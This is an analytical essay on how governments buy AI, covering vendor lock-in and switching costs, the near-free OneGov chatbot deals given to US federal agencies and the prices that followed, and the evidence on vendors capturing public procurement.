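Language models are probably easier to replace than a database or an office suite. Most of them take text and return text through similar programming interfaces, so a developer can sometimes switch by changing a few lines of code. New models appear every few months, so buyers often have reason to compare them. Microsoft and AWS have also begun supporting shared protocols that connect AI models to data and tools, or let agents from different companies work together. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of changing clouds at least somewhat.

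The evidence on replacement partly supports this view. The couple of weeks in the Tursio case is short compared with the time usually needed to replace a large government database, and borrowed prompts performed only slightly worse than ordinary ones.

However, rapid progress can also make switching less worthwhile. If a rival's system would be worth $200,000 a year more to the buyer but stays ahead for only six months, the buyer gains $100,000 by switching, so a switching cost of just over $100,000 would be enough to deter it. The buyer then loses little by missing that one improvement, but it may keep missing later ones.

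Agents are harder to replace than simple chat assistants. An agent that processes benefit claims needs permission to read records and act in several systems, and each permission must be configured and approved. Assistants also accumulate context, such as earlier conversations, staff preferences and notes on ongoing cases. A new assistant without this context would be less useful at first, even if its model were better.

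Office suites tie buyers in more strongly. If an agency's AI assistant comes as part of its word processor and email, switching to an equivalent service would mean integrating a rival assistant with that software or replacing the suite. In October 2026 the CMA proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator impose tailored rules on the company without finding wrongdoing. The CMA is considering rules on bundling and on customers' ability to use other AI tools alongside or instead of Microsoft's Copilot (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*).

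The law firm Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* says the CMA's initial evidence put Microsoft's share above 70% for several products over a number of years. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) told the CMA that 98% of English councils use Microsoft products and that the UK public sector spent £1.9 billion on Microsoft licences in 2024/25. The provider has an interest in regulation because it competes for the same customers. Still, its figures show how many public bodies could receive an AI assistant through software they already use.

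Microsoft replied that its products face intense competition and that the CMA's earlier findings on licences were out of date. It also says that Copilot works alongside competing services. But compatibility alone does not make it easy to switch if an agency has already paid for Copilot in its bundle and would have to pay again for the alternative. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

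Models are therefore becoming easier to replace, but the software around them can still make it hard for a buyer to leave. An agency that buys model access through a programming interface and keeps its own prompts, tests and data can switch suppliers much more easily than one whose assistant came with its office suite. The agency can lose that advantage if it builds its AI agents with one vendor's tools. A suite vendor could change the model behind its assistant every year, and its customers would still find it just as hard to leave.

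### An agency that stays ten years with the best vendor

If an agency has used the same AI vendor for ten years and that vendor is the best available, the agency would choose it again. By the earlier definition, the agency is therefore not locked in, however high its switching costs are.

An agency whose current vendor is the best choice is still vulnerable if switching costs are high, because the vendor could overcharge it without losing the contract. The agency would then be locked in to a vendor that was no longer the best choice. The length of the relationship is weak evidence of lock-in, since most cloud customers would stay with their provider for ten years at current switching rates.

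Prices are better evidence. If the vendor charges the agency more than it charges new customers for the same service, it is probably taking advantage of how hard it is for the agency to leave. The comparison should exclude introductory prices, which lower new customers' bills for the first year or two.

The agency's past decisions can also help show whether it is locked in. If a rival was clearly better for three years and the agency did not move, switching costs are a likely reason. A six-month lead is much weaker evidence, because a sensible buyer might ignore it even if moving were fairly cheap. If the agency regularly picks other vendors for new projects that need no connection to its old systems, and keeps the incumbent only for old work, it probably would not choose the incumbent if it were starting again.

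If an agency acknowledges in its renewal file that a rival is cheaper but justifies staying by the cost of moving, as the Agriculture Department reportedly did, that is close to direct proof of lock-in. Agencies have little reason to write this down unless a rule requires it. A sudden drop in switching costs, such as the end of egress fees, can also provide evidence. If many similar agencies then leave the vendor, switching costs were probably holding them back.

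A product can be the best choice for an agency because of lock-in. A vendor's assistant may work better with the agency's documents because the same vendor controls the office suite and rivals cannot connect to it properly. The agency would then choose that assistant afresh, but only because it already has the suite. Similarly, the agency in the licence example prefers Microsoft's cloud because of the Microsoft software it runs. The useful test in both cases is whether the agency would choose the whole set of products again if it had none of them.

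The agency can gather some of this evidence itself. Every few years, it could move one small task to a rival supplier and record what the move cost, how long it took and how well the rival performed. It could not simply multiply that cost to estimate the cost of moving everything, because some work, such as security authorisation, covers many tasks at once. But it would have a measured cost and a working alternative when it negotiated its next renewal.

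## Near-free AI offers to government: bargain or bait

A vendor can afford to charge customers very little at first if they will find it expensive to leave. In August 2025, leading AI companies began offering federal agencies their chat assistants for a dollar or less through OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates a single deal with a software company for the whole government.

The offers look like introductory prices, set well below cost for a first period to win later sales at a higher price. An agency gains if it saves more at the start than the vendor can later add to its bills. Some of the first offers ended in autumn 2026, so a few of the terms that followed are now known.

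### What the vendors offered

GSA (2025) announced the first AI deal, which gave each agency ChatGPT Enterprise for $1. According to MeriTalk, the price covered one year, and OpenAI added staff training and 60 days of unlimited use of its advanced models. A GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT* that agencies had previously paid $191 per user per year. An agency with 1,000 users could therefore pay $1 instead of $191,000 for the year.

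Anthropic offered Claude at the same price, and GSA announced Google's Gemini at 47 cents per agency. In September 2025 xAI offered Grok for 42 cents, which GSA (2025) described as the lowest price and longest term so far. Microsoft made Copilot free for up to a year for agencies that already had its top office licence.

The table compares the first prices with those in GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list updated in November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", GSA's new name for AI.

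| Product | First price per agency | Terms in November 2026 | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | 50% off tokens until December 2028 | All levels of government |
| Claude Enterprise | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 | All levels of government |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 | $0.47 until February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Grok for Government | $0.42 | $0.42 until March 2027 | Federal agencies |
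| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 | $0.25 until March 2027 | Federal agencies |

Most of the first offers were for chat assistants, though Google's also included cloud services and AI agents. Agencies that wanted to connect their own software to Claude through an API got no discount until October 2026, when Anthropic extended the discount to every product "for the first time" (*Expanding our partnership with GSA*, 2026). The lack of an API discount probably limited how dependent agencies became on Claude, because an agency with only a chat assistant has few workflows to rebuild if it leaves. The newer discounts make it cheaper to build agents on one vendor's models, and agents are harder to replace than chat assistants.

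### Prices after the first year

The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini offers were due to end on 30 September 2026. By May, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for AI through OneGov, which gave about 3.4 million people access, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Far fewer people may have used it, since OpenAI counted just over a million users across federal, state and local government.

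OpenAI's new deal replaced the flat $1 fee with a half-price charge for each token used. GSA says agencies pay no platform fee and need not commit to a minimum. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, OpenAI also waived a $15 monthly licence fee per user, and about 23 million public employees can now get access.

Anthropic first extended its $1 offer by a month. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) gives the price as $1 per user, while reports from 2025 give it as $1 per agency. Either way, it was a tiny fraction of the usual price. Anthropic then also moved to token pricing, with a 40% discount that it expects to save the government $1 billion. If the savings are measured against list prices, the government would have to buy $2.5 billion worth of Claude services at list price, and pay $1.5 billion, to save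 that much. Anthropic therefore seems to expect large sales to follow its $1 offer.

Outsiders cannot easily check how good the new prices are. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026) notes that the public documents do not give a token price or the list price from which OpenAI takes its discount. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he expected vendors to explain their costs at renewal. With a percentage discount, agencies also pay more if the list price rises. The OpenAI agreement includes "most-favored pricing protections", which normally entitle a buyer to any lower price that the vendor gives similar customers but do not usually stop the vendor from raising its price for everyone.

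Token pricing suits an agency whose staff rarely use the assistant, but it makes the bill hard to predict. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a warning from the research firm Forrester that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. If 1,000 employees each use tokens with a list price of $20 a month, an agency paying half price spends $120,000 a year. If 50 of them start running agents that each use $500 of tokens a month at list price, the annual bill rises to $264,000.

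During the $1 year, an extra question cost the agency nothing, so staff had no reason to limit their use. The vendor can now earn more from the habits staff formed without raising its price per token. GSA's own platform, USAi, was similarly free to agencies when it launched in 2025 and now charges a platform fee plus the cost of usage.

### The economics of a free first year

The economist Paul Klemperer analysed this kind of pricing in the 1980s, and he and Joseph Farrell surveyed the research in 2007. In the simplest model, identical sellers compete over two periods. A customer picks a seller in the first period and pays a switching cost, *S*, to change sellers in the second.

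In the second period, each seller can charge its existing customers up to *S* more than its costs, because switching would cost them *S*. Each new customer is therefore worth *S* in later profit, so sellers compete by cutting the first price to *S* below cost. Over both periods, the customer pays no more than if switching were free, because the early discount equals the later surcharge.

In practice, if few sellers compete at the start, the initial discount will be smaller than the later surcharge. Some buyers also commit too readily because they don't foresee the surcharge. Farrell and Klemperer concluded that switching costs tend to raise average prices, although in theory they can lower them.

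In a simple example, rival vendors charge $240 a year for one seat, meaning one employee's access, or $960 over four years. Another vendor gives away the first year, then charges $240 a year plus a surcharge. After the free year, the buyer could switch to a rival for the remaining three years at $720 plus the switching cost. The vendor can therefore charge up to that total for those three years before the buyer would save money by leaving.

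| | Switching cost of $150 | Switching cost of $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Free first year, then three paid years | $870 | $1,120 |
| Rival for all four years | $960 | $960 |
| Buyer's gain from the offer | $90 | −$160 |

With a switching cost of $400, the surcharge is about $133 a year, so the vendor charges $373 a year, while a rival would charge a new customer $240.

The example assumes that:

- the products are equally good and rivals' prices stay the same;
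- the vendor knows the buyer's switching cost and has made no promise about later prices;
- the buyer would have paid for a product in the first year;
- a dollar counts the same in every year.

The break-even switching cost is $240, the price of the free year. It stays at $240 even if all vendors cut their later prices by half, because the buyer would get that cut from any vendor. If an employee's time costs $60 an hour, $240 equals four hours, so a free year of chat is a bargain if each employee can move to another assistant in less time than that, including the time spent rebuilding saved projects and learning the new product.

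An agency that hands out assistants because they are free is more likely to lose from the offer than one that was about to buy them. Suppose an agency would otherwise have waited a year before buying, and the free year is worth only $60 per employee to it. It loses if the switching cost is more than $60 per employee.

If a seat also costs $240 to provide and the switching cost is $400, competing sellers in the simple theory would cut the first price to $400 below cost, which means paying the buyer $160 to take the product. The OneGov vendors stopped just above zero. They could add free training, but a cheque to each new agency would raise obvious legal questions. A free year therefore leaves the buyer $160 short, and it can't fully compensate any buyer whose switching cost exceeds a year's price.

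A promise about later prices protects the buyer better. If the vendor commits in advance to charge no more than $240 in each later year, the buyer pays $720 in total and gains $240, whatever its switching cost. The promise is worth $400 to the buyer with the highest switching cost.

### The case for the offers

GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and reached roughly 3.5 million employees. That is about $400 per employee, roughly twice the $191 a year that agencies had been paying for ChatGPT, although some employees have access to several products. GSA doesn't explain its method, and the estimate depends heavily on which normal price it used for comparison. Maginative's *OpenAI Is Offering ChatGPT Enterprise to the Entire Federal Government for $1* gives a typical business price of about $60 a month, or $720 a year, nearly four times what agencies had been paying.

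The savings are also smaller if agencies would have bought fewer seats at full price. An agency that gives 1,000 people ChatGPT for $1, but would otherwise have bought only 200 seats, saves about $38,000 rather than $191,000. It saves nothing on the other 800 seats, though the people using them may still benefit.

The argument that these offers let agencies run trials is stronger. Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing service, says agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy acquisition. An ordinary contract can take two years to award, and the models on offer would have changed by then. An agency can learn more from a cheap trial than from a sales demonstration, as long as someone records the results.

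GSA also made deals with several vendors at once, which gives agencies some protection against depending on one. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rolled out ChatGPT and, a couple of months later, Claude, according to FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide*. When the government told agencies to stop using Claude in early 2026, HHS already had another assistant.

### The case against them

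Small companies usually can't afford to give the whole federal government a year of service. One of them, the AI platform company Ask Sage, filed a protest with GAO in August 2025 against the OpenAI and Anthropic deals and later added Google's. Bell summarises its arguments in *GSA’s $1 or Less AI Deals*. Commercial platforms usually cost $20 to $35 per user per month, so Ask Sage questioned whether GSA could find a $1 price reasonable. It also said that the low first price could reduce competition without clear prices for later years, and that some of the products lacked required security approvals.

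The concern about later competition is sound, even though Ask Sage had an obvious interest in stopping the deals. In the four-year example, a buyer with a switching cost of $400 has three years left after the free one. If the first vendor charged $240 a year, an equally good rival would have to charge less than $107 a year to win the buyer over, so even a more efficient company might lose. GSA made its first direct OneGov contract with a small business only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

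Agencies that signed up in 2025 also had little public information about later prices. A reseller's page for Gemini stated only that customers would have to renew at a per-user price. The page for ChatGPT stated that prices would depend on the number of users, but OpenAI later switched to charging by token. The discounted renewal prices were lower than critics had feared, but agencies could not have relied on that when they signed.

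Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, warns that a breach at one of a few companies could expose data from much of the government, and that the companies might retain or reuse what agencies give them. The agreement with OpenAI partly addresses the concern about reuse, since it bars the company from training its models on agency data, according to Maginative. The risk of a breach remains and would exist at any price, but a near-free offer increases it by spreading the same product quickly to many agencies.

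Near-free AI offers have a recent precedent in security software. After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, Microsoft offered government customers a "free" security upgrade and $150 million in technical services. In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) presents this as a warning that such offers are never really free. The comparison is imperfect, because removing a security system is riskier than changing a chat assistant.

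HHS provides the best evidence of dependence so far. In October 2026, with the $1 offer about to end, it announced that it would award Anthropic a sole-source contract to keep Claude running until it could hold a broader competition. *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (Alder, 2026) reports the department's reasoning that only Claude could meet the requirement, because the requirement was to continue the existing Claude service. An agency could use the same argument to justify renewing any product it already uses.

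Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, told Alder that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. Several rivals also sell the services the notice listed, such as drafting, summarising and data analysis. HHS had also managed without Claude for several weeks earlier in the year. A court then blocked the government's directive, and GSA restored Anthropic's products on 3 April, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

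The interruption shows that HHS could stop using Claude, though an employee of the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, said that losing it would "wipe out 18 months of efforts", according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude*. Those efforts would have begun in 2024, well before the first $1 offer, so OneGov cannot have caused all of this dependence. HHS may also think that Claude is better, and its open competition should help show whether it would choose Claude again.

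### What would settle the argument

On present evidence, the offers were probably a bargain for agencies that used them for ordinary chat. Those agencies got a nearly free year and can now either leave or pay half price or slightly more, with no minimum. Agencies that built their daily work around one product may have done worse, but nobody has published the figures needed to tell.

The most useful missing figure is the switching cost per employee. Agencies that lost access to Claude in early 2026 could estimate it from the hours their staff spent moving to other assistants. Those that switched within a few days probably still got a bargain.

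It would also help to know whether agencies keep buying the assistant they tried first. Most of the offers were open to every federal agency, so chance and timing probably decided some of the first choices. If similar agencies that started with different vendors each stay with their first one, switching costs or habit are a likely reason. If most of them move to whichever product performs best in tests, the free year did little to lock them in.

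Renewal bills could show whether vendors charge dependent agencies more. The published discounts are the same for agencies that have used the product for a year and those that have never tried it, which makes it harder to charge existing users extra. GSA should soon have some evidence, because OpenAI must give it data on usage and savings, and the agreement includes a progress check after one year. To judge the savings properly, GSA would also need to ask agencies what they would have bought at the ordinary price.

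### Is a one-dollar price a payment to the buyer?

Charging $1 for something worth $191,000 is economically the same as charging the full price and handing back $190,999. But the most important of the five conditions that made site commissions harmful was that other people paid for the service. The AI offers don't meet that condition, because agencies pay their own later bills.

The incentives are less well matched over time, because the officials who claim the savings may have left before any surcharge is due. GSA's income also rises when the free period ends. Its 0.75% fee is less than a cent on a $1 sale, but would be about $11 million on $1.5 billion of sales through its catalogue.

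US law generally treats a near-free offer as a discount. 31 U.S.C. 1342 bars federal agencies from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies, mainly to stop people from doing work that nobody ordered and then demanding payment. It does not cover services that a company contracts to provide for free. In 2004, for example, GAO allowed GSA to hire property brokers who charged it no fee and collected commissions from landlords instead.

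Agencies also generally need permission from Congress to accept gifts, because a gift would let them do more than Congress has funded. Buying an assistant for $1 under a contract open to every agency is a purchase. The ethics rules for individual officials also do not count something the government has obtained under a contract as a gift. Staff can therefore use the assistant, but a vendor still can't give the contracting officer a personal gift.

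Federal purchasing rules use the term "buying-in" for bidding below expected costs with a plan to recover the loss through later changes to the contract or overpriced follow-on contracts. The rules do not forbid the low bid, but they tell contracting officers to prevent the company from recovering its losses this way, for example by getting it to commit to prices for later years before the first contract begins.

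GSA's public terms for the first OneGov deals showed no such commitment. The new agreements are better because they fix a percentage discount for more than two years, but the list price can still rise. The near-free offers for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity run until February and March 2027, so GSA still has time to agree on what agencies will pay for them afterwards.

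## Procurement capture: how vendors come to shape what the state buys

A vendor can also win business by influencing what an agency thinks it needs, without paying the agency or making it expensive to leave. The theory behind this comes from research on regulators, where the economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their own regulation, which then operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's paper never used the phrase "regulatory capture", though the two are now closely associated.

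### When influence counts as capture

Stigler proposed inferring a regulation's purpose from who gains and who loses. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture too easy to find. Almost every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners will nearly always succeed. An industry can also benefit from a good rule, a mistake or a coincidence.

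Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public because the industry set out to make it do so. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things. Adapted to a public buyer, they are:

1. An account of the public interest that is specific enough to be wrong. For a purchase, this could be the need the agency recorded before it spoke to vendors, met at the lowest total cost to the agency and the people who use the service.
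2. A shift away from that interest. The agency's specifications, choices or oversight favour a vendor in ways the recorded need does not explain, and this continues over several purchases or renewals.
3. Action by the vendor that plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that statutes can help define the public interest. This approach works fairly well for US purchasing, where "full and open competition" is a basic principle, as Eyre notes. An agency that keeps avoiding competition without a valid reason has moved away from a goal Congress set.

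Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture also requires the industry to have knowingly pushed against the public interest. That is too strict for procurement, because a salesperson can sincerely believe in a product that doesn't suit the buyer, and the public loses just as much. Causation is harder to prove, since the agency might have chosen the same product anyway.

Capture also comes in degrees. Weak capture reduces the benefit of regulation, while strong capture leaves the public worse off than having no regulation. Suppose the best assistant for the benefits office is worth $500,000 a year and costs $300,000, a gain of $200,000. If a vendor persuades the office to buy a product worth $400,000 that costs $350,000, the capture is weak: the gain falls to $50,000, but the office is still better off than with no assistant. If the product were worth only $300,000, the capture would be strong.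 The office would lose $50,000 a year and should cancel the product even without a replacement.

Companies that lose a contract have a reason to blame capture. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* examined 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration. Groups that took part in the same decision disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when they defined capture the same way. Those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to say that capture had occurred. A losing bidder may still be right that an agency wrote its specification for a rival, but the complaint alone is weak evidence.

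### Influence through a shared outlook

Officials can sincerely favour a vendor. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asked why US bank regulators so often sided with the banks before the 2008 crisis, although many of their decisions were controversial at the time. Kwak argues that regulators are more likely to accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social circle.

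In one experiment, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others, even though the army had formed the platoons at random. In another, players labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz were offered more money, although the labels were effectively random. Kwak also reports that when a bank executive mistook a visitor from the bank's regulator for a member of the new consumer protection bureau, the visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you."

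Something similar could easily happen in AI procurement. The leading AI companies are prestigious, and an official who wants to modernise an agency may identify more with their engineers than with the caseworkers who will use the product.

Kwak accepts that proving this kind of influence is usually impossible, because officials also have respectable reasons for their decisions. The experiments show that group membership and status affect people in small games, but the effect on a large contract could be much weaker. Still, rules about money would not prevent this influence. Bribery laws cover payments to a person and a ban on site commissions covers payments to the institution, but an official who trusts one vendor too much has received no payment.

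### Specifications and single bids

A vendor can gain the most before the competition opens. *Agency Independence, Campaign Contributions, and Favoritism in US Federal Government Contracting* (Fazekas, Ferrali and Wachs, 2022) describes how a politician could steer a contract at each stage. The agency could set requirements so specific that only one company can meet them. Officials could then score that company's bid generously, and later check its work leniently or raise the contract's value.

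A tailored requirement is often hard to tell from a legitimate one. In 2018 the Defense Department invited bids for JEDI, a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Bidders needed at least three existing data centres, 150 miles apart, that met a federal security standard. Oracle did not qualify and argued that the terms unfairly limited competition. It also pointed out that a former Amazon employee had worked on the department's early planning for the contract and then returned to Amazon.

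In *Oracle America v. United States* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected Oracle's challenge to the Defense Department's JEDI cloud contract. The court accepted that the department needed the contract's security requirement. It also upheld the contracting officer's finding that the conflict of interest of a department employee with ties to Amazon had not tainted the competition. Microsoft had won the contract in 2019, which makes it less likely that the employee fixed the result for Amazon. The department cancelled JEDI in 2021 and replaced it with a contract shared among several vendors.

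A specification that only one company can meet will usually attract one bid, so researchers treat single bids as a warning sign. But a single bid can also result from an unusual need or a short deadline. Suppose an agency tailors 100 of its 1,000 purchases to a particular vendor. If 80% of those and 20% of the other 900 attract a single bid, the agency will have 260 single-bid purchases, of which only 80 were tailored. Auditors should look at single-bid awards first, but in this example they would find nothing wrong with more than two thirds of them.

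### Donations and political connections

Fazekas and colleagues combined seven such warning signs into one risk score and calculated it for US federal contracts awarded between 2004 and 2015. They matched the contracts with political donations by people at the winning companies. To make fair comparisons, they looked at contracts for the same kind of product, awarded by the same agency in the same state during the same congressional term.

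A rise in a company's donations from $10,000 to $5 million was associated with an increase in risk of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the risk scores follow a bell curve, this would move an average contract from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Most of the effect came from donations to the president's party. In the agencies least protected from politics, the same rise in donations added a further third of a standard deviation, which would move the contract to about the 72nd percentile.

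Larger federal contracts need approval from political appointees, so the researchers could compare contracts above and below the approval thresholds. Donors' contracts looked riskier when an appointee took part, which suggests that appointees are one route by which donations influence awards. However, the risk score describes only the circumstances of an award, and a company could win without competition and still do good work at a fair price.

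An election that suddenly changes who holds power gives better evidence that connections themselves matter. Goldman, Rocholl and So (2013), in *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts*, studied the 1994 election, when the Republicans took control of both houses of Congress. Companies whose directors had ties to the Republicans then won considerably more government business, while those with ties to the Democrats won less. The directors' skills did not change with the election, so they cannot easily explain the shift. The result also held when the researchers controlled for industry, which makes it less likely that the new majority was just buying different things.

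Unlike the two studies above, *Political connections and misallocation of procurement contracts* provides evidence of overpayment, using data from Ecuador. Politically connected companies were more likely to win contracts that officials could award at their discretion, and they charged more for standard goods and services. They were also less efficient, which added 1.5% to 3.5% to the cost of what they supplied. Prices for standard goods can be compared because quality hardly varies. It would be much harder to show that a connected AI company had overcharged, since its product always differs somewhat from its rivals'.

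Political connections do not always go with higher profits. US defence contractors with politically connected boards earned smaller excess profits than those without.

### Officials who join vendors

An official who hopes to work for a vendor has a reason to treat it well, and a former official who already works for one knows which people in government to contact. *Political Connections and Government Contracting* (2024), which covers companies around the world, found that politically connected companies are more likely to win government contracts and that their contracts are larger.

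A link between hiring former officials and winning contracts does not prove favouritism. Former military officers, for example, know what the armed forces need, which could help a company that hires them make a better product. A company that expects to win more defence work also has a reason to hire them.

Proving that a future job changed a purchase usually requires a confession, because without one investigators may have only an official who changed jobs and a price that experts could dispute. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, negotiated a job with Boeing in 2002 while overseeing the Air Force's plan to lease tanker aircraft from the company. After pleading guilty to conspiracy in 2004, she admitted that she had agreed to a higher price than was appropriate, partly as a "parting gift" to Boeing. She also admitted that Boeing's employment of her daughter and son-in-law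 had influenced other decisions.

### How much waste comes from corruption

An agency can also overpay when no official gains from it. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Prat, Bandiera and Valletti, 2008) calls this passive waste. Active waste benefits the person who decides, for example through a bribe. The paper examines what Italian public bodies paid for standardised goods around the time Italy set up a national purchasing agency.

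The new agency made it possible to distinguish active waste, which benefits the official, from passive waste, which does not. An official who profits from overpaying a supplier has a reason to avoid the agency, while one who overpays through lack of skill or excessive red tape has a reason to use it. If the bodies that pay the most are also the most likely to switch to the agency, their waste is probably passive. On this basis, Prat and colleagues estimated that 83% of the waste was passive.

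Vendors may still have contributed to the 83%. Passive waste includes every case in which the official received nothing, even if the official overpaid because a vendor gave bad advice. Capture through advice or shared outlook, which seems the most likely kind in AI procurement, would therefore mostly count as passive. The result does suggest that rules against bribery and gifts would not prevent most waste, at least for the goods in the Italian study.

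Central government bodies paid at least 22% more than semi-autonomous agencies for equivalent goods, with local governments in between. This is some evidence that giving buyers more discretion can improve results. In Ecuador, however, discretion created an opportunity for connected companies. The American results may help explain the difference, because donations mattered least in the agencies that politicians controlled least. Discretion is probably safer with professional buyers who do not depend on politicians for their jobs.

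### What is known about AI purchases

The evidence on AI purchasing consists mostly of interviews. In the seven cities Johnson and colleagues studied, employees often could not judge vendors' claims. One privacy specialist's department asked vendors for a statistic measuring how well their models fit the data, but could not tell whether the answers were good. Vendors also tested their products on their own data, so their results could not be compared.

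Many vendors refused to answer basic questions, saying the information was their intellectual property. Several would not reveal how accurate their systems were for different demographic groups. Others were more open, including a drone vendor that described its product's limitations, which helped the city avoid using the drones where they were inaccurate.

A vendor can also change what a city has bought after the contract begins. Some vendors added AI features to software that cities already used and refused to let the cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. But employees in several cities struggled to switch off AI features in software their work depended on, so lock-in made the vendors' choices harder to resist.

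Vendors can avoid competitive bidding by donating their products. Palantir gave its predictive policing software to New Orleans as a "philanthropic gift". *Fairness Theatre* (2026) lists donations, along with subscriptions and cheap purchases, among the ways AI enters public institutions without a review.

These accounts show that vendors often know much more than buyers and sometimes use this advantage, but not that the cities chose worse products as a result. The researchers did not compare what the cities bought with what a better-informed buyer would have chosen. They also found their 19 interviewees partly through personal contacts and did not interview vendors, who might have explained some of the refusals differently.

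Officials who seek independent advice may find that their advisers also have ties to the industry. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that the large majority of computer science academics have worked for big technology companies or received money from them. It also criticises a 2024 policy proposal for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta. A buyer who knows about an adviser's funding can ask for a second opinion, although the funding does not make the adviser wrong.

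Research on AI companies' political influence mostly concerns regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. For a 2024 paper, Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences US policy. Fifteen mentioned influence over which issues get attention, ten mentioned influence over academics, and seven mentioned the industry's status, one of Kwak's three mechanisms. The interviews show which channels informed people find plausible, but not how often the channels work or whether they affect purchases.

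Vendors' staff can also enter government directly. In June 2025 the US Army made senior technology figures from companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI part-time officers to advise it on technology. Palantir and OpenAI sell to the Defense Department. The arrangement brings in skills that the Army finds hard to hire, but it also creates the kind of personal ties that Kwak describes. Showing that the advice favoured anyone's employer would require evidence about particular purchases.

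The table applies the test to the tanker lease, JEDI and two purchases described earlier.

| Purchase | Did it shift away from the public interest? | Did the vendor cause the shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing tanker lease | Yes, the official admitted agreeing to too high a price | Yes, at least partly, through the job it offered |
| JEDI cloud contract | Not shown; the court accepted the disputed requirement | Not shown, despite a conflict of interest |
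| GSA's extra chatbot | Possibly, since GSA had never stated a need for it | Yes, the vendor offered it |
| HHS's award to keep Claude | Possibly; the later competition should help to show this | Not shown; switching costs could explain the award |

Even the tanker lease, the clearest case of wrongdoing, counts as capture only because it was part of a longer pattern, as Druyun's admissions about other contracts show. GSA's chatbot could easily have been a one-off mistake.

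### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Attracting more bidders helps little if the specification already favours one company. A rule that requires at least two bids is easy to satisfy with a second company that has no chance of winning. Fazekas and colleagues use the lack of competing bids as a sign of favouritism but do not test what happens when an agency attracts more. An agency that receives one bid could ask other vendors why they did not bid. If several cite the same requirement, the agency can check before signing whether it needs that requirement.

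Disclosure works only if somebody can use the information. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, wrote the AI FactSheet, a standard set of 23 questions for AI vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) reports that agencies struggle to interpret the answers. Cities would get more useful information from a few questions with clear minimum standards, or from having every vendor run the same test.

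The 2018 federal budget bill barred agencies from requiring bidders to reveal their political donations. There is a reasonable argument for the ban, even though it looks like an attempt to hide favouritism, because officials who knew which bidders had donated would also know whom to favour. Agencies could still inform the public by publishing donations next to each contract after the award.

*Awarding Influence* (2025), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, proposes that Texas stop awarding no-bid contracts to companies whose political committees, officers or officers' close relatives have recently donated more than a set amount. Nobody has tested this ban, but no-bid contracts are a sensible target because favouritism is easiest without rival bids. Companies could partly avoid the ban by donating through a trade association.

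Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before joining a vendor, also lack direct evidence that they work. US law bars officials who held certain key roles in a contract worth more than $10 million from accepting pay from the contractor for a year. This makes it harder to reward an official with an immediate job, but the company can still hire the official a year later, and the rule does not cover vendors' staff who join the government. A much longer wait would close part of the gap but could discourage AI specialists from taking government jobs, and many agencies already have too few of them.

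The evidence for in-house expertise is stronger. *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization* found that prices fell by 22% for Italian public bodies that kept buying for themselves after the national agency opened. The paper attributes this mainly to information, which helped most when less competent buyers were purchasing more complex technology. AI buyers are often in that position, though AI products are harder to compare than most goods.

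A saving much smaller than 22% would pay for some expertise. If an agency spends $10 million a year on AI and three specialists cost it $600,000 a year, they would pay for themselves by cutting that spending by 6% or preventing one bad $600,000 purchase each year. A city that spends $500,000 a year on AI would have to share specialists with other cities.

Expert reviewers also need the authority to reject purchases. In one city that Johnson and colleagues studied, every AI purchase had to pass a review. When a vendor told an IT director there that basic performance information was "proprietary", the director refused the purchase. Reviewers in other cities lacked that power, and purchases often went ahead even when the vendor failed to meet the city's standards. Giving reviewers a veto costs little if the city already employs them, but it could let one overcautious reviewer block useful tools,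 so departments should be able to appeal.

One agency can collect price information for all public buyers, which keeps the cost low. Italian public bodies could compare their suppliers' prices with those of the national purchasing agency. American cities cannot yet do this properly for AI, because the public documents on GSA's discounts leave out token prices.

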